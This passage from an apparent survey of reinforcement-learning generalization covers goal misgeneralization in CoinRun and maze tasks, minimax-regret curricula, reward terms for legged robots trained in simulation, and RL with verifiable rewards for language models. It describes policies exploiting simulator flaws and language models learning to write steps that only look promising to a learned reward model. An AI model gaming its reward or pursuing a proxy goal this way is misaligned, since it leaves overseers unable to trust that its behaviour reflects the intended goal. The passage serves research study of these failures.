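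By contrast, adding more levels with the coin at the end would not have resolved the ambiguity, no matter how many were added. In the original CoinRun experiments by Cobbe and colleagues, the unseen levels also had the coin at the end, so even high scores on them could not reveal the problem. The agents that kept going to the corner of the maze show that the amount of variety needed also differs between tasks.

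It is hard to know what to vary in practice, because training holds more conditions fixed than anyone can list. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns to arrange a user's social life before a pandemic and keeps booking restaurants once it begins. The published failures don't show how often such fixed conditions cause problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin test as its example of goal misgeneralization, but Langosco and colleagues designed that test to produce the failure, and Shah and colleagues say they did the same with many of their own examples.

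### Training for the worst level

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) ask whether training could find the informative levels automatically. They call a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is best for the proxy does clearly worse on the true goal than the best policy for that goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and let ε be the optimization error, the amount by which the trained policy may fall short of the best possible return. Returns lie between 0 and 1.

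Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes, so α = 0.01, and training stops within ε = 0.02 of the best average return. If we ignore discounting, two policies give these results.

| Policy | Average return in training | Return when the cheese is elsewhere | Largest regret in any maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |

Both policies are within 0.02 of the best training average, so both count as good enough. The first theorem generalizes this to any case where α ≤ ε. Some policy that is near-optimal in training then pursues the proxy everywhere, because failing in all the distinguishing levels lowers its training average by at most α. The theorem doesn't determine which policy the network will learn. An α above ε doesn't guarantee safety. With α = 0.05 and the same ε, a near-optimal policy could still go to the corner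 in 40% of the distinguishing mazes, since 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02.

The second theorem concerns minimax regret, which means making the largest regret over all levels as small as possible. A policy that sees the whole maze could in principle have zero regret everywhere. If training gets within 0.02 of that ideal, the policy's regret is at most 0.02 in any maze, however rare that maze was in training, and so at most 0.02 on average over any mixture of mazes. This rules out the corner policy, which has a regret of 1. When the agent can't see the whole maze, the bound also includes the regret that no policy could avoid.

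The two theorems use the same ε, but getting within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is much harder than getting within ε of the best average. If ε is 0.02, an agent can fail completely in one maze out of a hundred and still meet the average condition. The regret condition requires near-perfect play in every maze, and nobody knows how to ensure that with a neural network.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomization with PLR and ACCEL, two curricula that concentrate training on levels with high estimated regret, in three grid worlds with α varied from 0.001% to 10%. In two of the worlds, a maze with cheese usually in the corner and a version of keys and chests, agents trained with domain randomization misgeneralized until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. The 2% that was enough in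 CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

The curricula usually found the rare distinguishing levels and replayed them more often. In the maze with cheese in the corner, all of them worked at α = 1%, and some worked at lower values. ACCEL was robust in all three worlds at every positive α when the program calculated each level's best possible return exactly, but that calculation is rarely possible outside small grids.

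The more realistic version uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a level as its estimate of the best possible return there. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in keys and chests. Suppose a level has three chests, and an agent busy collecting keys has never opened more than one. The estimated maximum and the agent's current return are both 1, so the estimated regret is 0, while the true regret is 2. The curriculum therefore passes over a level that the agent needs to train on.

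If α is 0, PLR has no distinguishing levels to replay. ACCEL can create them by randomly editing ordinary levels, and it prevented misgeneralization in some tests at α = 0, but only when those edits could produce a distinguishing level. The editor's designer has to make such edits possible, but doesn't need to know which proxy the agent will learn.

This reflects the method's first assumption, that the training program can reach distinguishing levels. The second is that the reward is correct on those levels. A designer who programmed the CoinRun reward as "10 points for reaching the end" would see no problem while the coin was at the end, and moving the coin would then reinforce the mistake. Designers are also least likely to have checked the reward on rare and strange levels. Without distinguishing levels, no choice of training objective is enough to ensure the agent learns the right goal.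 A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that if two goals have the same best policies in every training situation but different ones elsewhere, training may produce a fully capable agent with the wrong goal.

### Test levels without rewards

A designer may have access to the new levels but no rewards for them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent as usual, with the coin at the right-hand end, and then let it explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without any reward. Their algorithm compared the new images with the old ones and produced two reward functions that fitted the training data, one that rewarded reaching the end and one that rewarded reaching the coin. These are the results on 50,000 new levels.

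| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule that always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Maximizes the average of the two candidate rewards | 65.4% |
| Trains on the candidate that a person picked | 71.7% |

For the last agent, a person chose between the candidate rewards by looking at one image for each. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new kind of level, using its own estimate of the chosen reward. It turned back for coins that the standard agent left behind.

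"Solving" goal misgeneralization, as the paper's subtitle puts it, is too strong a description for an agent that misses the coin in 28% of levels. The method also needs images from the new environment, which makes it a form of adaptation. Armstrong and one of his four co-authors worked for a company, Aligned AI, and the paper describes the proprietary algorithm in too little detail for others to repeat the test. Still, the approach addresses the ambiguity directly. Someone has to notice that two goals fit the data and ask which was meant, and in this case a single answer was enough to choose between them.

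Reading the policy before deploying it can also reveal the ambiguity. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies in the form of small decision trees. In one grid world, the goal and the lava never moved during training, and the tree showed that the agent had not learned to head for the goal itself. Tests with the goal and lava in new places confirmed this. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, but the agent got stuck in those tests, so it was a capability failure under Langosco and colleagues' distinction. A tree that a person can read is also much simpler than the networks in the other experiments.

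## Robots trained in simulation and used in the world

A simulator never matches a physical robot and its surroundings exactly. Real motors respond a little late, legs weigh slightly more or less than in simulation, and the ground gives way. A policy trained in simulation therefore always faces a new situation when it runs on a robot, a step roboticists call sim-to-real transfer. Researchers created novelty deliberately when they moved the coin or the cheese, but here it arises without anyone designing it. Engineers also train many walking robots with a long list of reward and cost terms, chosen partly for their effect on the real machine.

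### Ten terms for one walking robot

In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a walking policy for the A1, the four-legged robot that Westenbroek and colleagues also used. The policy uses no camera. It receives the joints' angles and speeds, the body's tilt and whether each foot is touching the ground, and it sets target angles for 12 joints 100 times per second. Its reward is a weighted sum of ten terms.

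| Term | Weight | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed, up to 0.35 m/s | +20 | Standing still |
| Sideways speed and turning, squared | −21 | Drifting off course |
| Vertical speed of the body, squared | −2 | Bouncing |
| Roll and pitch, squared | −1.5 | Leaning |
| Speed of feet on the ground, squared | −0.8 | Slipping |
| Size of the action, squared | −0.07 | Extreme joint targets |
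| Change in force on the feet, squared | −0.02 | Hard landings |
| Work done by the motors | −0.002 | Wasted energy |
| Joint speed, squared | −0.002 | Very fast leg movements |
| Change in torque, squared | −0.001 | Jerks |

The weights are hard to compare because the terms have different units. Walking at full speed earns 20 × 0.35 = 7 points per step, and a foot sliding at 0.5 m/s subtracts 0.2. If all 12 motors change their torque by 5 newton metres between steps, the robot loses 0.3, although the torque-change term has the smallest weight.

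Several of the penalties stop the policy from using behavior that works only in a simulator. One common problem is bang-bang control, in which the policy jumps between extreme commands. According to *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), such policies exploit a simulator's peculiarities and are bound to fail on hardware. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Robust Locomotion using Demonstrations from Trajectory Optimization* (2021) explains that a real robot can't change torque very quickly, and that hard landings can damage it. *SayTap* (2023) labels its penalties by purpose and lists those on changing actions and unwanted body movement under "Sim-to-Real".

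These terms therefore work partly by reducing the novelty the robot meets. A smooth gait keeps the motors in conditions where the simulator is accurate, much as the stability cost kept the queues short in Pavse and colleagues' work. This helps with simulator errors, but it helps less with something new in the surroundings, such as ice.

The penalties also make learning harder at the start. At full weight, the penalties for moving the joints were so large that the A1 policy learned to stay in place. Kumar and colleagues therefore began with very small penalties and raised them on a fixed schedule.

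### Taking terms away

To avoid damaging the robot, Kumar and colleagues compared their policy on hardware with only two alternatives, the manufacturer's controller and the same policy without its adaptation module. They didn't run the obvious experiment of removing one reward term, retraining the policy and comparing the two versions on the real robot.

In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) reduced the reward to three terms: a bonus for staying upright, a penalty for missing the target speed or drifting, and an energy penalty of 0.04 times the motors' power in watts. At a target speed of 0.9 m/s, the bonus is 18 points per step. A robot that stands still loses all 18 points for missing the target speed, while one that walks at the right speed on 50 watts loses 2 to the energy penalty and keeps 16.

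Without the energy penalty, every steady gait at the target speed earns the same 18 points, so the reward doesn't determine how the legs should move. In simulation, the policies that Fu and colleagues trained this way tapped the ground rapidly, and one walked off the terrain after four seconds. The researchers considered these gaits unusable on the real robot because they could burn out its motors. With the energy penalty, the robot walked at 0.375 m/s, trotted at 0.9 m/s and bounced at 1.5 m/s, although no reward term specified a gait. Foot slip, joint speed and changes in torque also fell during training, although none of them was penalized directly. The real A1 used the same gaits in three timed trials at each speed.

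The energy penalty wasn't enough on its own. The successful policies had trained on slightly uneven ground, and when Fu and colleagues kept the penalty but made the ground perfectly flat, all ten runs ended in tilted, unstable gaits. They also trained a separate policy for each speed, since a single policy for all speeds at first learned only to walk and trot. For rough terrain, they suggest adding back some of the other penalties to protect the hardware.

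Other experiments give similar hints. The 2021 work on demonstrations trained hopping and bounding policies in two stages. The first stage had no term for soft contacts, and its policies landed hard and transferred less well. The stages differed in other ways too, so the missing term may not explain the whole difference. *PGTT* (2025) changed one term at a time. On 7 cm stairs, removing a reward for moving the feet in the right phase lowered the success rate from 83.4% to 75.5%, while removing a penalty on foot contacts lowered it only to 82.6%.

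Comparisons on real robots tend to be much smaller. In *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), a humanoid climbed stairs in 10 of 10 trials with the full method and in 8 of 10 with a variant labelled "No Edge". If the two versions were equally reliable, two failures in 20 trials would both come from the same version about 47% of the time.

### Training ranges that widen by themselves

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) is a better-controlled test of training variety because its main comparison changed only the training environments. The simple reward stayed the same throughout. The hand was rewarded for progress towards the next target position, gained 5 points for reaching it and lost 20 for dropping the object.

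The method, automatic domain randomization, starts with a single simulated environment. Each parameter, such as the object's size or surface friction, has a range that initially contains one value. From time to time, the program sets one parameter to the edge of its range, draws the others at random and records how well the policy does. The program widens the range at that edge if the policy's average performance over many such tests is high enough, and narrows it if the average is too low.

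In the easier of two tasks, the hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended after 50 successes, a drop or a timeout. The table shows the average number of successes, with standard errors for the ten trials on the real hand.

| Policy | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranges, 14 days of training | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 |
| Widening ranges, 14 days of training | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 |
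| Widening ranges, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 |
| Policy from an earlier project, as first reported | 43.4 | 18.8 ± 5.4 |
| The same earlier policy, tested again | 33.8 | 4.0 ± 1.7 |

The first two policies had the same reward, network and training time, but the one trained with widening ranges achieved about five times as many successes on the real hand. The simulated test did not reveal this difference because it drew its environments from the fixed ranges that the first policy had trained on. OpenAI's researchers had adjusted the ranges by hand in the earlier project but did not do so again after changing the robot, so the result shows the advantage of wide ranges over outdated ones. Well-tuned fixed ranges might have done better.

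The last two rows are for the same policy, and its score fell by almost four fifths between the two tests. The researchers presume that changes to the robot and the simulator caused the drop. A difference this large between robots in two separate papers could therefore have nothing to do with their rewards or training environments.

The harder task was to scramble a Rubik's cube by following a given sequence of 43 moves: 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. By symmetry, this is as hard as solving it. The best policy completed at least half of the sequence in 60% of ten trials and all of it in 20%. These results relied on a cube with built-in sensors. When cameras had to detect the angles of the faces as well, the rates were 20% and 0%.

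The researchers also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still turned several faces in each case, but the researchers did not measure how much worse it performed.

The policy's memory probably helped. In simulation, it took about 5.6 seconds to flip the cube the first time and about 4 seconds for later flips. When the researchers abruptly changed the physics, its flips slowed and then sped up again. The policy had learned to adjust to its current environment, even though the reward had no term for doing so.

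### Mud, snow and stairs

In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues trained a blind controller for ANYmal, a larger four-legged robot, using only rigid simulated ground. A teacher policy learned from rewards and received the exact shape of the terrain and the forces on the robot's feet as input. A student policy then learned to imitate the teacher from a history of joint and body movements, which a real robot can measure. The reward affected the student only through the teacher. Training favoured terrain that the current policy could cross in 50% to 90% of attempts.

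The student controlled real robots without a failure in mud, snow, thick vegetation and running water, and in four 60-minute missions with two robots in a DARPA competition. It still climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm with a 10 kg load, which was nearly a quarter of the robot's weight and had not been simulated. Lee and colleagues point out as a limitation that it will walk off a cliff if commanded to.

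Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, added a terrain height map, which the robot builds from its cameras or laser scanner. They report no falls in any deployment, including a 2.2 km mountain hike that took 78 minutes, two minutes longer than a hiking guide's estimate. The robot stopped only to have a loose shoe fixed and its batteries changed. In an indoor test with ten trials per height, it reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm, while the blind controller's success rate began to drop at 20 cm.

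Miki and colleagues' training also produced a policy that exploited a flaw in the simulator. The vertical faces of the simulated stairs sloped slightly, and the policy learned to use the slope, so it transferred poorly to real stairs. They fixed this by building the stairs from boxes, without adding a reward term. They had adjusted the reward terms by watching the policy's behaviour in simulation, where exploiting such a flaw can look like skill.

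Some of the robot's most impressive feats had close counterparts in training. It kept walking when the researchers covered its sensors, and in 10% of training episodes the student had received heavy noise that simulated a complete loss of terrain information. Other noise imitated the misleading height readings that snow and vegetation produce.

Kumar and colleagues trained the A1 robot's policy with a summary of 17 properties of the environment, including friction, load and motor strength. The real robot adapts by using a second network to estimate this summary from its last half second of movement. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of episodes with this network, 52.1% without it and 76.2% with the true values. Those tests included little that was new, since friction ranged from 0.04 to 6.0, compared with 0.05 to 4.5 in training.

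The A1 robot had not trained on stairs or on ground that sinks or shifts. Outdoors, it still crossed sand, mud and tall grass in every trial, walked down steps on a hiking trail in 70% of trials, and crossed piles of cement or pebbles in 80%. Indoors, it carried up to 12 kg with a high success rate after training with at most 6 kg. Without the adaptation network, it mostly stayed upright under heavy loads but stopped moving forward.

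### Limits in place of penalties

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* that tuning a list of penalties often takes several months, because changing one weight alters the effect of the others. They kept three reward terms and turned the remaining requirements into limits, for example on joint speed. Their algorithm trains the policy to maximize reward, with a penalty that is negligible while the policy's average cost is well below a limit and rises steeply as the cost approaches it.

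They trained controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot this way, and had to change only one reward weight between robots. The designer still has to set more than ten limits, but these are easier to choose. For example, a maximum joint speed is a physical quantity that a program can read from the robot's specifications, whereas a weight of 0.002 on squared joint speed has no physical meaning, and a value that suits a light robot may be wrong for a heavy one.

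*CaT* (2024), short for "Constraints as Terminations", uses a simpler method. When the simulated robot breaks a limit, the episode may end at random, and the robot then loses the rewards it would have collected later. If it expects another 10 points, a violation that ends the episode with probability 0.2 reduces that by 2 points on average. This works only if the expected future reward is positive, because if it were negative, the robot would gain by breaking the limit. The method runs on top of ordinary PPO, and the paper uses it to train Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, to cross difficult terrain. Miki and colleagues similarly ended training episodes after a collision, a large tilt or excessive torque.

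The limits make it easier to reuse a training method on another robot, but each robot still needs its own training. This doesn't mean a policy trained under limits will cope better with unfamiliar ground. In Kwon and colleagues' study, policies trained under similar limits missed their safety targets on new patients.

Researchers still use long lists of reward terms. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) trains a four-legged robot with 14 of them, whose weights range from 0.00002 to 10. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) avoids most of the weight tuning by using only powers of ten as weights and keeping each secondary term's contribution one or two orders of magnitude below the task rewards.

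### Humanoids in 2026

Recent work has moved to two-legged robots, which fall more easily. In *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026), a G1 humanoid succeeded in 37 of 40 trials on stepping stones, stairs, gaps and beams. In *RPL* (2026), a G1 completed 6 of 10 runs over a whole course with a slope, stairs and stepping stones, where a single misstep ended the run. In the failed runs, the robot caught its foot on the edge of a stone or stair, or its load swung. The two results are compatible, because a robot that passes each obstacle 37 times out of 40 would get through six in a row about 63% of the time.

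Some of these robots met conditions outside their training range. In *SSR* (2026), a humanoid crossed a 90 cm gap and climbed a 45 cm platform with high success rates over 20 trials each, then walked 1.3 km through an industrial park without a misstep. In *Watch Your Step* (2026), the success rate was only slightly lower on out-of-distribution terrains (83.1%) than on training terrains (84.6%), but the share of falls rose from 3.3% to 5.2%. *Locomotion Beyond Feet* (2026) reports that a policy for climbing over a 12 cm wall worked for walls between 9 and 14 cm.

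Randomizing a simulation over wide ranges doesn't help if it varies the wrong parameters. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tested a humanoid walking over a 6 cm thick gym mat. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization fell every time, regardless of random seed, while those trained with disturbances added to their joint torques all crossed the mat. Varying masses and friction on hard ground may never produce the forces of a soft surface, but disturbing the joint torques directly can produce similar ones.

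A single controller for many different bodies is harder to achieve. Kim and colleagues discuss an earlier attempt for four-legged robots, which varied the simulated body during training. They note that it produced cautious movement and was tested only on simple behaviour indoors. *SSR* and *PGTT* each applied their training method to a second robot, which again shows that the method can be reused, but not that one policy can control both bodies.

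### How much a walk without a fall can show

The trial counts are too small to establish high reliability. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 26%, and twenty in twenty with a rate of up to 14%. Long outdoor walks contain many more steps, but an operator usually chooses the route and steers, so a blind robot's record of no falls may be partly due to the operator keeping it away from cliffs.

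Reporting also varies in quality. Kumar and colleagues ran five indoor trials per method but stopped after two when a method failed drastically. This was sensible for the hardware, but it leaves those failure rates uncertain. *ParkourFormer* (2026) lists 19 successes in 20 trials on outdoor stairs and 20 in 20 on grassland, but its text describes the outdoor entries as left blank until someone records the trials. Those numbers can't count as evidence until the contradiction is resolved.

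It is also difficult to attribute a success to the reward. Miki and colleagues' controller differed from Lee and colleagues' in its sensors, learning algorithm, terrain and reward. Results from the block-turning hand show that changing the training environments alone can make a large difference on real hardware. The best evidence about reward terms comes from simulation, where removing the energy penalty produced gaits that the researchers considered too risky to try on a robot.

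The terrain may also be less new to the policy than it looks to us. In *UniReLo* (2026), outdoor grass was the only real test surface without a simulated counterpart in training. Lee and colleagues never simulated mud, but a blind controller can detect mud only through its effects on the foot, which lands late, slips or meets resistance. Steps, low friction and random pushes can cause similar joint movements on rigid ground. Kumar and colleagues write that training should cover what the robot will encounter in the real world. Comparing joint readings from mud with those from training could test this explanation. The known limits are at least consistent with it. Miki and colleagues' robot can't free a leg from a narrow hole or climb onto a high ledge, which would take movements very different from walking.

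## Language-model agents trained with reinforcement learning

A walking robot's policy starts with random weights and learns everything from its simulator, whereas a language model is first pre-trained to predict the next piece of text across a large part of the internet. The language model can write code, do algebra and follow instructions before reinforcement learning begins, so a task that never occurred in the reinforcement learning may still be familiar to it. Outsiders can rarely check whether a task is new to a model, because AI companies seldom publish the pre-training data or the tasks the model was trained on afterwards. Langosco and colleagues, by contrast, knew that their CoinRun agents had hardly ever seen a coin in the middle of a level, because they had generated the levels themselves.

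### Rewarding answers that a program can check

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The policy is the language model itself, each piece of text it writes is an action, and the reward depends on whether a program accepts the final result. A common version has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, say eight.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
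3. The learning algorithm subtracts the group's average. If two answers are right, the average is 0.25, so right answers get +0.75 and wrong ones −0.25.
4. An update makes the text of the right answers more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable.

If all eight answers are wrong, every difference is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would get a right answer in only about one group in 1,250. The reward therefore directly affects only what the model already does at least occasionally. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping the questions that the current model answers correctly some of the time, much as some curricula do with mazes.

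### Changed rules and changed views

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. They used two tasks to train a model that reads text and images, then changed the rules or appearance of each task.

In the card task, the model has to combine the values of four cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the instructions include these new values. With a king, an 8 and two 3s, the answer changes from 10 + 8 + 3 + 3 to (13 − 8 + 3) × 3. In the navigation task, the model follows directions through city streets. It trains with compass directions such as "north" and must then use relative ones such as "left". In the visual tests, red suits replace black ones and other cities replace New York.

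| Changed condition | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text, relative directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images, relative directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as images, red suits | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation from images, other cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

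The percentages are shares of problems solved, except in the two rows on relative directions, which give the share of correct steps. The last row covers 18 routes, so the number completed rose from 3 to 14 with reinforcement learning.

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% shows that the model could follow relative directions before fine-tuning and then lost the ability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes what the model learned as a lookup table from instruction phrases to compass directions. It attributes reinforcement learning's better outcome to the model learning from its own outputs. This explanation is plausible because neither kind of training varied the rule, so neither rewarded the model for reading it. Reinforcement learning shifts probability among answers the model already gives, which preserves more of its earlier behavior, including reading instructions.

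The gains from reinforcement learning were much smaller than the losses it avoided. With new card values, the model still failed 85% of the time. It also had several attempts at each problem, with feedback from a checker. Its performance on new rules improved by about 6 points with ten rounds of checking, but only half a point with one. Chu and colleagues also needed some supervised fine-tuning, because without it the model's output was too disorderly for reinforcement learning to work.

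Imitation does not have to fail like this. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) used a similar card task and a box-pushing puzzle in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. Supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on new variants when the training examples had varied instructions and included worked reasoning. Much of the original gap may therefore come from training examples that all stated the same rule, which designers can fix by changing the data.

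### One attempt or a thousand

A model can do better on unseen problems without learning to solve any new kind of problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate better performance from new problem-solving ability using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right.

Suppose that before reinforcement learning, a model solves each of ten test problems with probability 0.1 per attempt. Afterwards, it solves six of them with probability 0.9 per attempt and never solves the other four.

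| Attempts per problem (k) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 8 | 57% | 60% |
| 9 | 61% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 60% |

With one attempt, the trained model is more than five times as good. From nine attempts on, the untrained model is better, because it still varies its approach on the four problems that the trained model has given up on. (In practice, researchers draw n answers, count the c right ones and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C counts the ways to choose k answers. With one right answer out of four, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.)

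Yue and colleagues found this crossing in several families of models, with several learning algorithms, and in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one set of mathematics problems, a model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points lower after reinforcement learning at k = 128. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, with 1,024 attempts at each, a model solved 23 before reinforcement learning and 19 after, all of them among the original 23. The original model could also have produced the trained model's reasoning with reasonable probability. They concluded that the training makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve but doesn't enable it to solve new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did extend what a model could solve.

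High values of k are a flawed measure of ability because a model can succeed by guessing. Answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues read solutions to some of the hardest problems and found valid reasoning for most, and a program that passes its tests is much harder to guess, so luck doesn't explain the whole result. The result may not matter to users who need one answer, since they will prefer the trained model, but someone who can check a thousand answers automatically may prefer the untrained one.

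### Longer training and composed problems

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that earlier experiments stopped too soon. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following. Its first-attempt success rate rose by about 15 points in mathematics and 55 points in logic puzzles. It also solved some puzzles that the original model had failed in every attempt, including a type of planning puzzle absent from training. On some mathematics tests, however, pass@k at large k stayed the same or fell, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The starting model had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning (distillation), so longer training may have brought out abilities it gained that way.

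Invented tasks give a cleaner test because they can't have appeared in the model's pre-training data. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave meaningless names to simple operations on strings of letters. They first taught a model each operation separately, then trained it with the definitions hidden. The model learned to combine operations when reinforcement learning used combinations of two, but not when it used only single operations. After training on combinations of two, the model could also handle some longer ones. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same two-operation problems didn't have this effect. So reinforcement learning can teach a model a new way to use skills it already has, provided the reward depends on using them that way.

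*OMEGA* (2025) tests models on generated mathematics problems that differ from the training problems in controlled ways. Reinforcement learning helped a good deal on harder versions of the training problems, but much less on problems that required combining two separately trained skills. It helped little or not at all on problems where the familiar method fails and the model has to find an unusual one.

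*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* continued the dispute in June 2026, and its title is a direct answer to Yue and colleagues' question. Both sides can be right about their own experiments. A finite number of failures never proves that a model's chance of success was zero. A model with a one in 10,000 chance of success on each attempt would fail 1,000 times in a row about 90% of the time. It is therefore hard to tell a new ability from a very rare one that training has made common, and the difference may not matter much to someone using the model.

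### When the reward hardly matters

An improvement on a familiar benchmark can be weak evidence that the reward was good. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model that many of these studies use, with random rewards. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Other model families showed no such gain.

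In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest an explanation. Given the first 60% of a question from that test, the model completed the rest correctly more than half the time, but it never did so on a newer test. It had probably read the older questions in pre-training. With freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

### More environments for agents with tools

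An agent that books flights or repairs software acts over many steps, calling other programs (its tools) and reading what they return. Training it on more environments requires building more tools, databases and rules for checking success, and language models now write many of these environments.

*Agent World Model* (2026) generated 1,000 of these environments, averaging about 35 tools each. Agents trained only in these synthetic environments improved on three outside benchmarks, and training on hundreds of environments worked better than training on ten. This matches the pattern in Procgen, although the model's broad knowledge makes it harder to tell how new the benchmarks were to it. *RLVE* (2025) found a similar effect with 400 kinds of puzzle whose difficulty adapted to the model. Training on all of them raised the average score on six reasoning tests by 3.37 points. Continuing the model's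 previous training raised it by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computation.

The training environment also affects how well agents generalize. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained agents in one domain and tested them in others. Training on Sokoban, a simple box-pushing game, transferred better to a simulated science laboratory than training in ALFWorld, a more realistic household environment. Transfer correlated with how much information the agent had to process at each step and how much planning the task required. Adding irrelevant details to the observations, a form of domain randomization, also improved transfer, presumably by teaching the agent what it can ignore.

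In the same experiments, supervised training by imitation before reinforcement learning protected the agent's abilities in the domains it covered but weakened transfer to domains it left out. Letting the agent write out its reasoning during reinforcement learning didn't always improve performance in the training domain, but it helped preserve performance in other domains.

### Paying for steps, charging for length

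A reward for the final answer doesn't show which step in a long solution was wrong. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal et al., 2024) therefore rewards each step for how much it changes the chance of eventual success. Suppose a solution starts with a 40% chance. A good substitution raises it to 70%, for a reward of 0.3, and then a sign error lowers it to 10%, for a reward of −0.6. If the final answer is wrong, the chance drops to 0 and the last step gets −0.1. The rewards add up to −0.4, whereas any route from the same start to a right answer would add up to +0.6.

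The step rewards thus add up to the outcome minus a constant, so with exact estimates they work like potential-based shaping. In practice, a trained network estimates the chances of success, and its estimates can be wrong for unfamiliar steps. The model may then learn to write steps that only look promising. For this reason, DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned reward models when they trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (2025) and used fixed rules to check answers and format.

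Step-by-step credit can also help a model reach a first success. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) studied invented programming tasks that a model failed on every attempt. Rewarding the model only for passing every test gave it nothing to learn from, so the researchers first rewarded it for the share of tests it passed and later switched to rewarding only a full pass. After a long period with almost no reward, its success rate jumped to nearly 100%. The skill carried over to variations and recombinations of the tasks, but only weakly to tasks that needed a different kind of solution.

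Penalties for length are the commonest form of cost shaping here, because long reasoning is expensive. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, state a target length in the question and use

reward = correctness − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|.

A correct answer earns 1, minus a penalty for missing the requested length. If the model uses 2,000 tokens (pieces of text) instead of 1,000, the penalty is 0.3 and it earns 0.7. After training on mathematics, the model also adjusted its length on law-school and general-knowledge questions, though less precisely. It missed the target by about 3% on average in mathematics and by 20% to 40% in the new subjects. As in *Robust Successor Features*, the agent receives as input the quantity that determines its cost, here the requested length.

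A penalty for tool calls needs more care because it can favor guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and each call subtracts 0.1. An agent that makes six calls and is right 70% of the time averages 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, while one that guesses without calls and is right 20% of the time averages 0.2. *Acting Less is Reasoning More* (2025) avoids this by multiplying the reward for a right answer by an efficiency factor. If six calls halve the reward, the first agent averages 0.35, more than the guesser's 0.2. The method cut tool calls by up to 68% with similar accuracy. But in an unfamiliar task, an agent that has learned to make few calls might stop looking too early, and a test on the usual questions would not reveal it.

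Length can also affect the reward by accident. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that a common algorithm divides each answer's update by its length. Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens then gets a tenth of the correction it would get in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. Training discourages long mistakes less than short ones, so wrong answers grow longer.

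### A flaw in the reward that spreads

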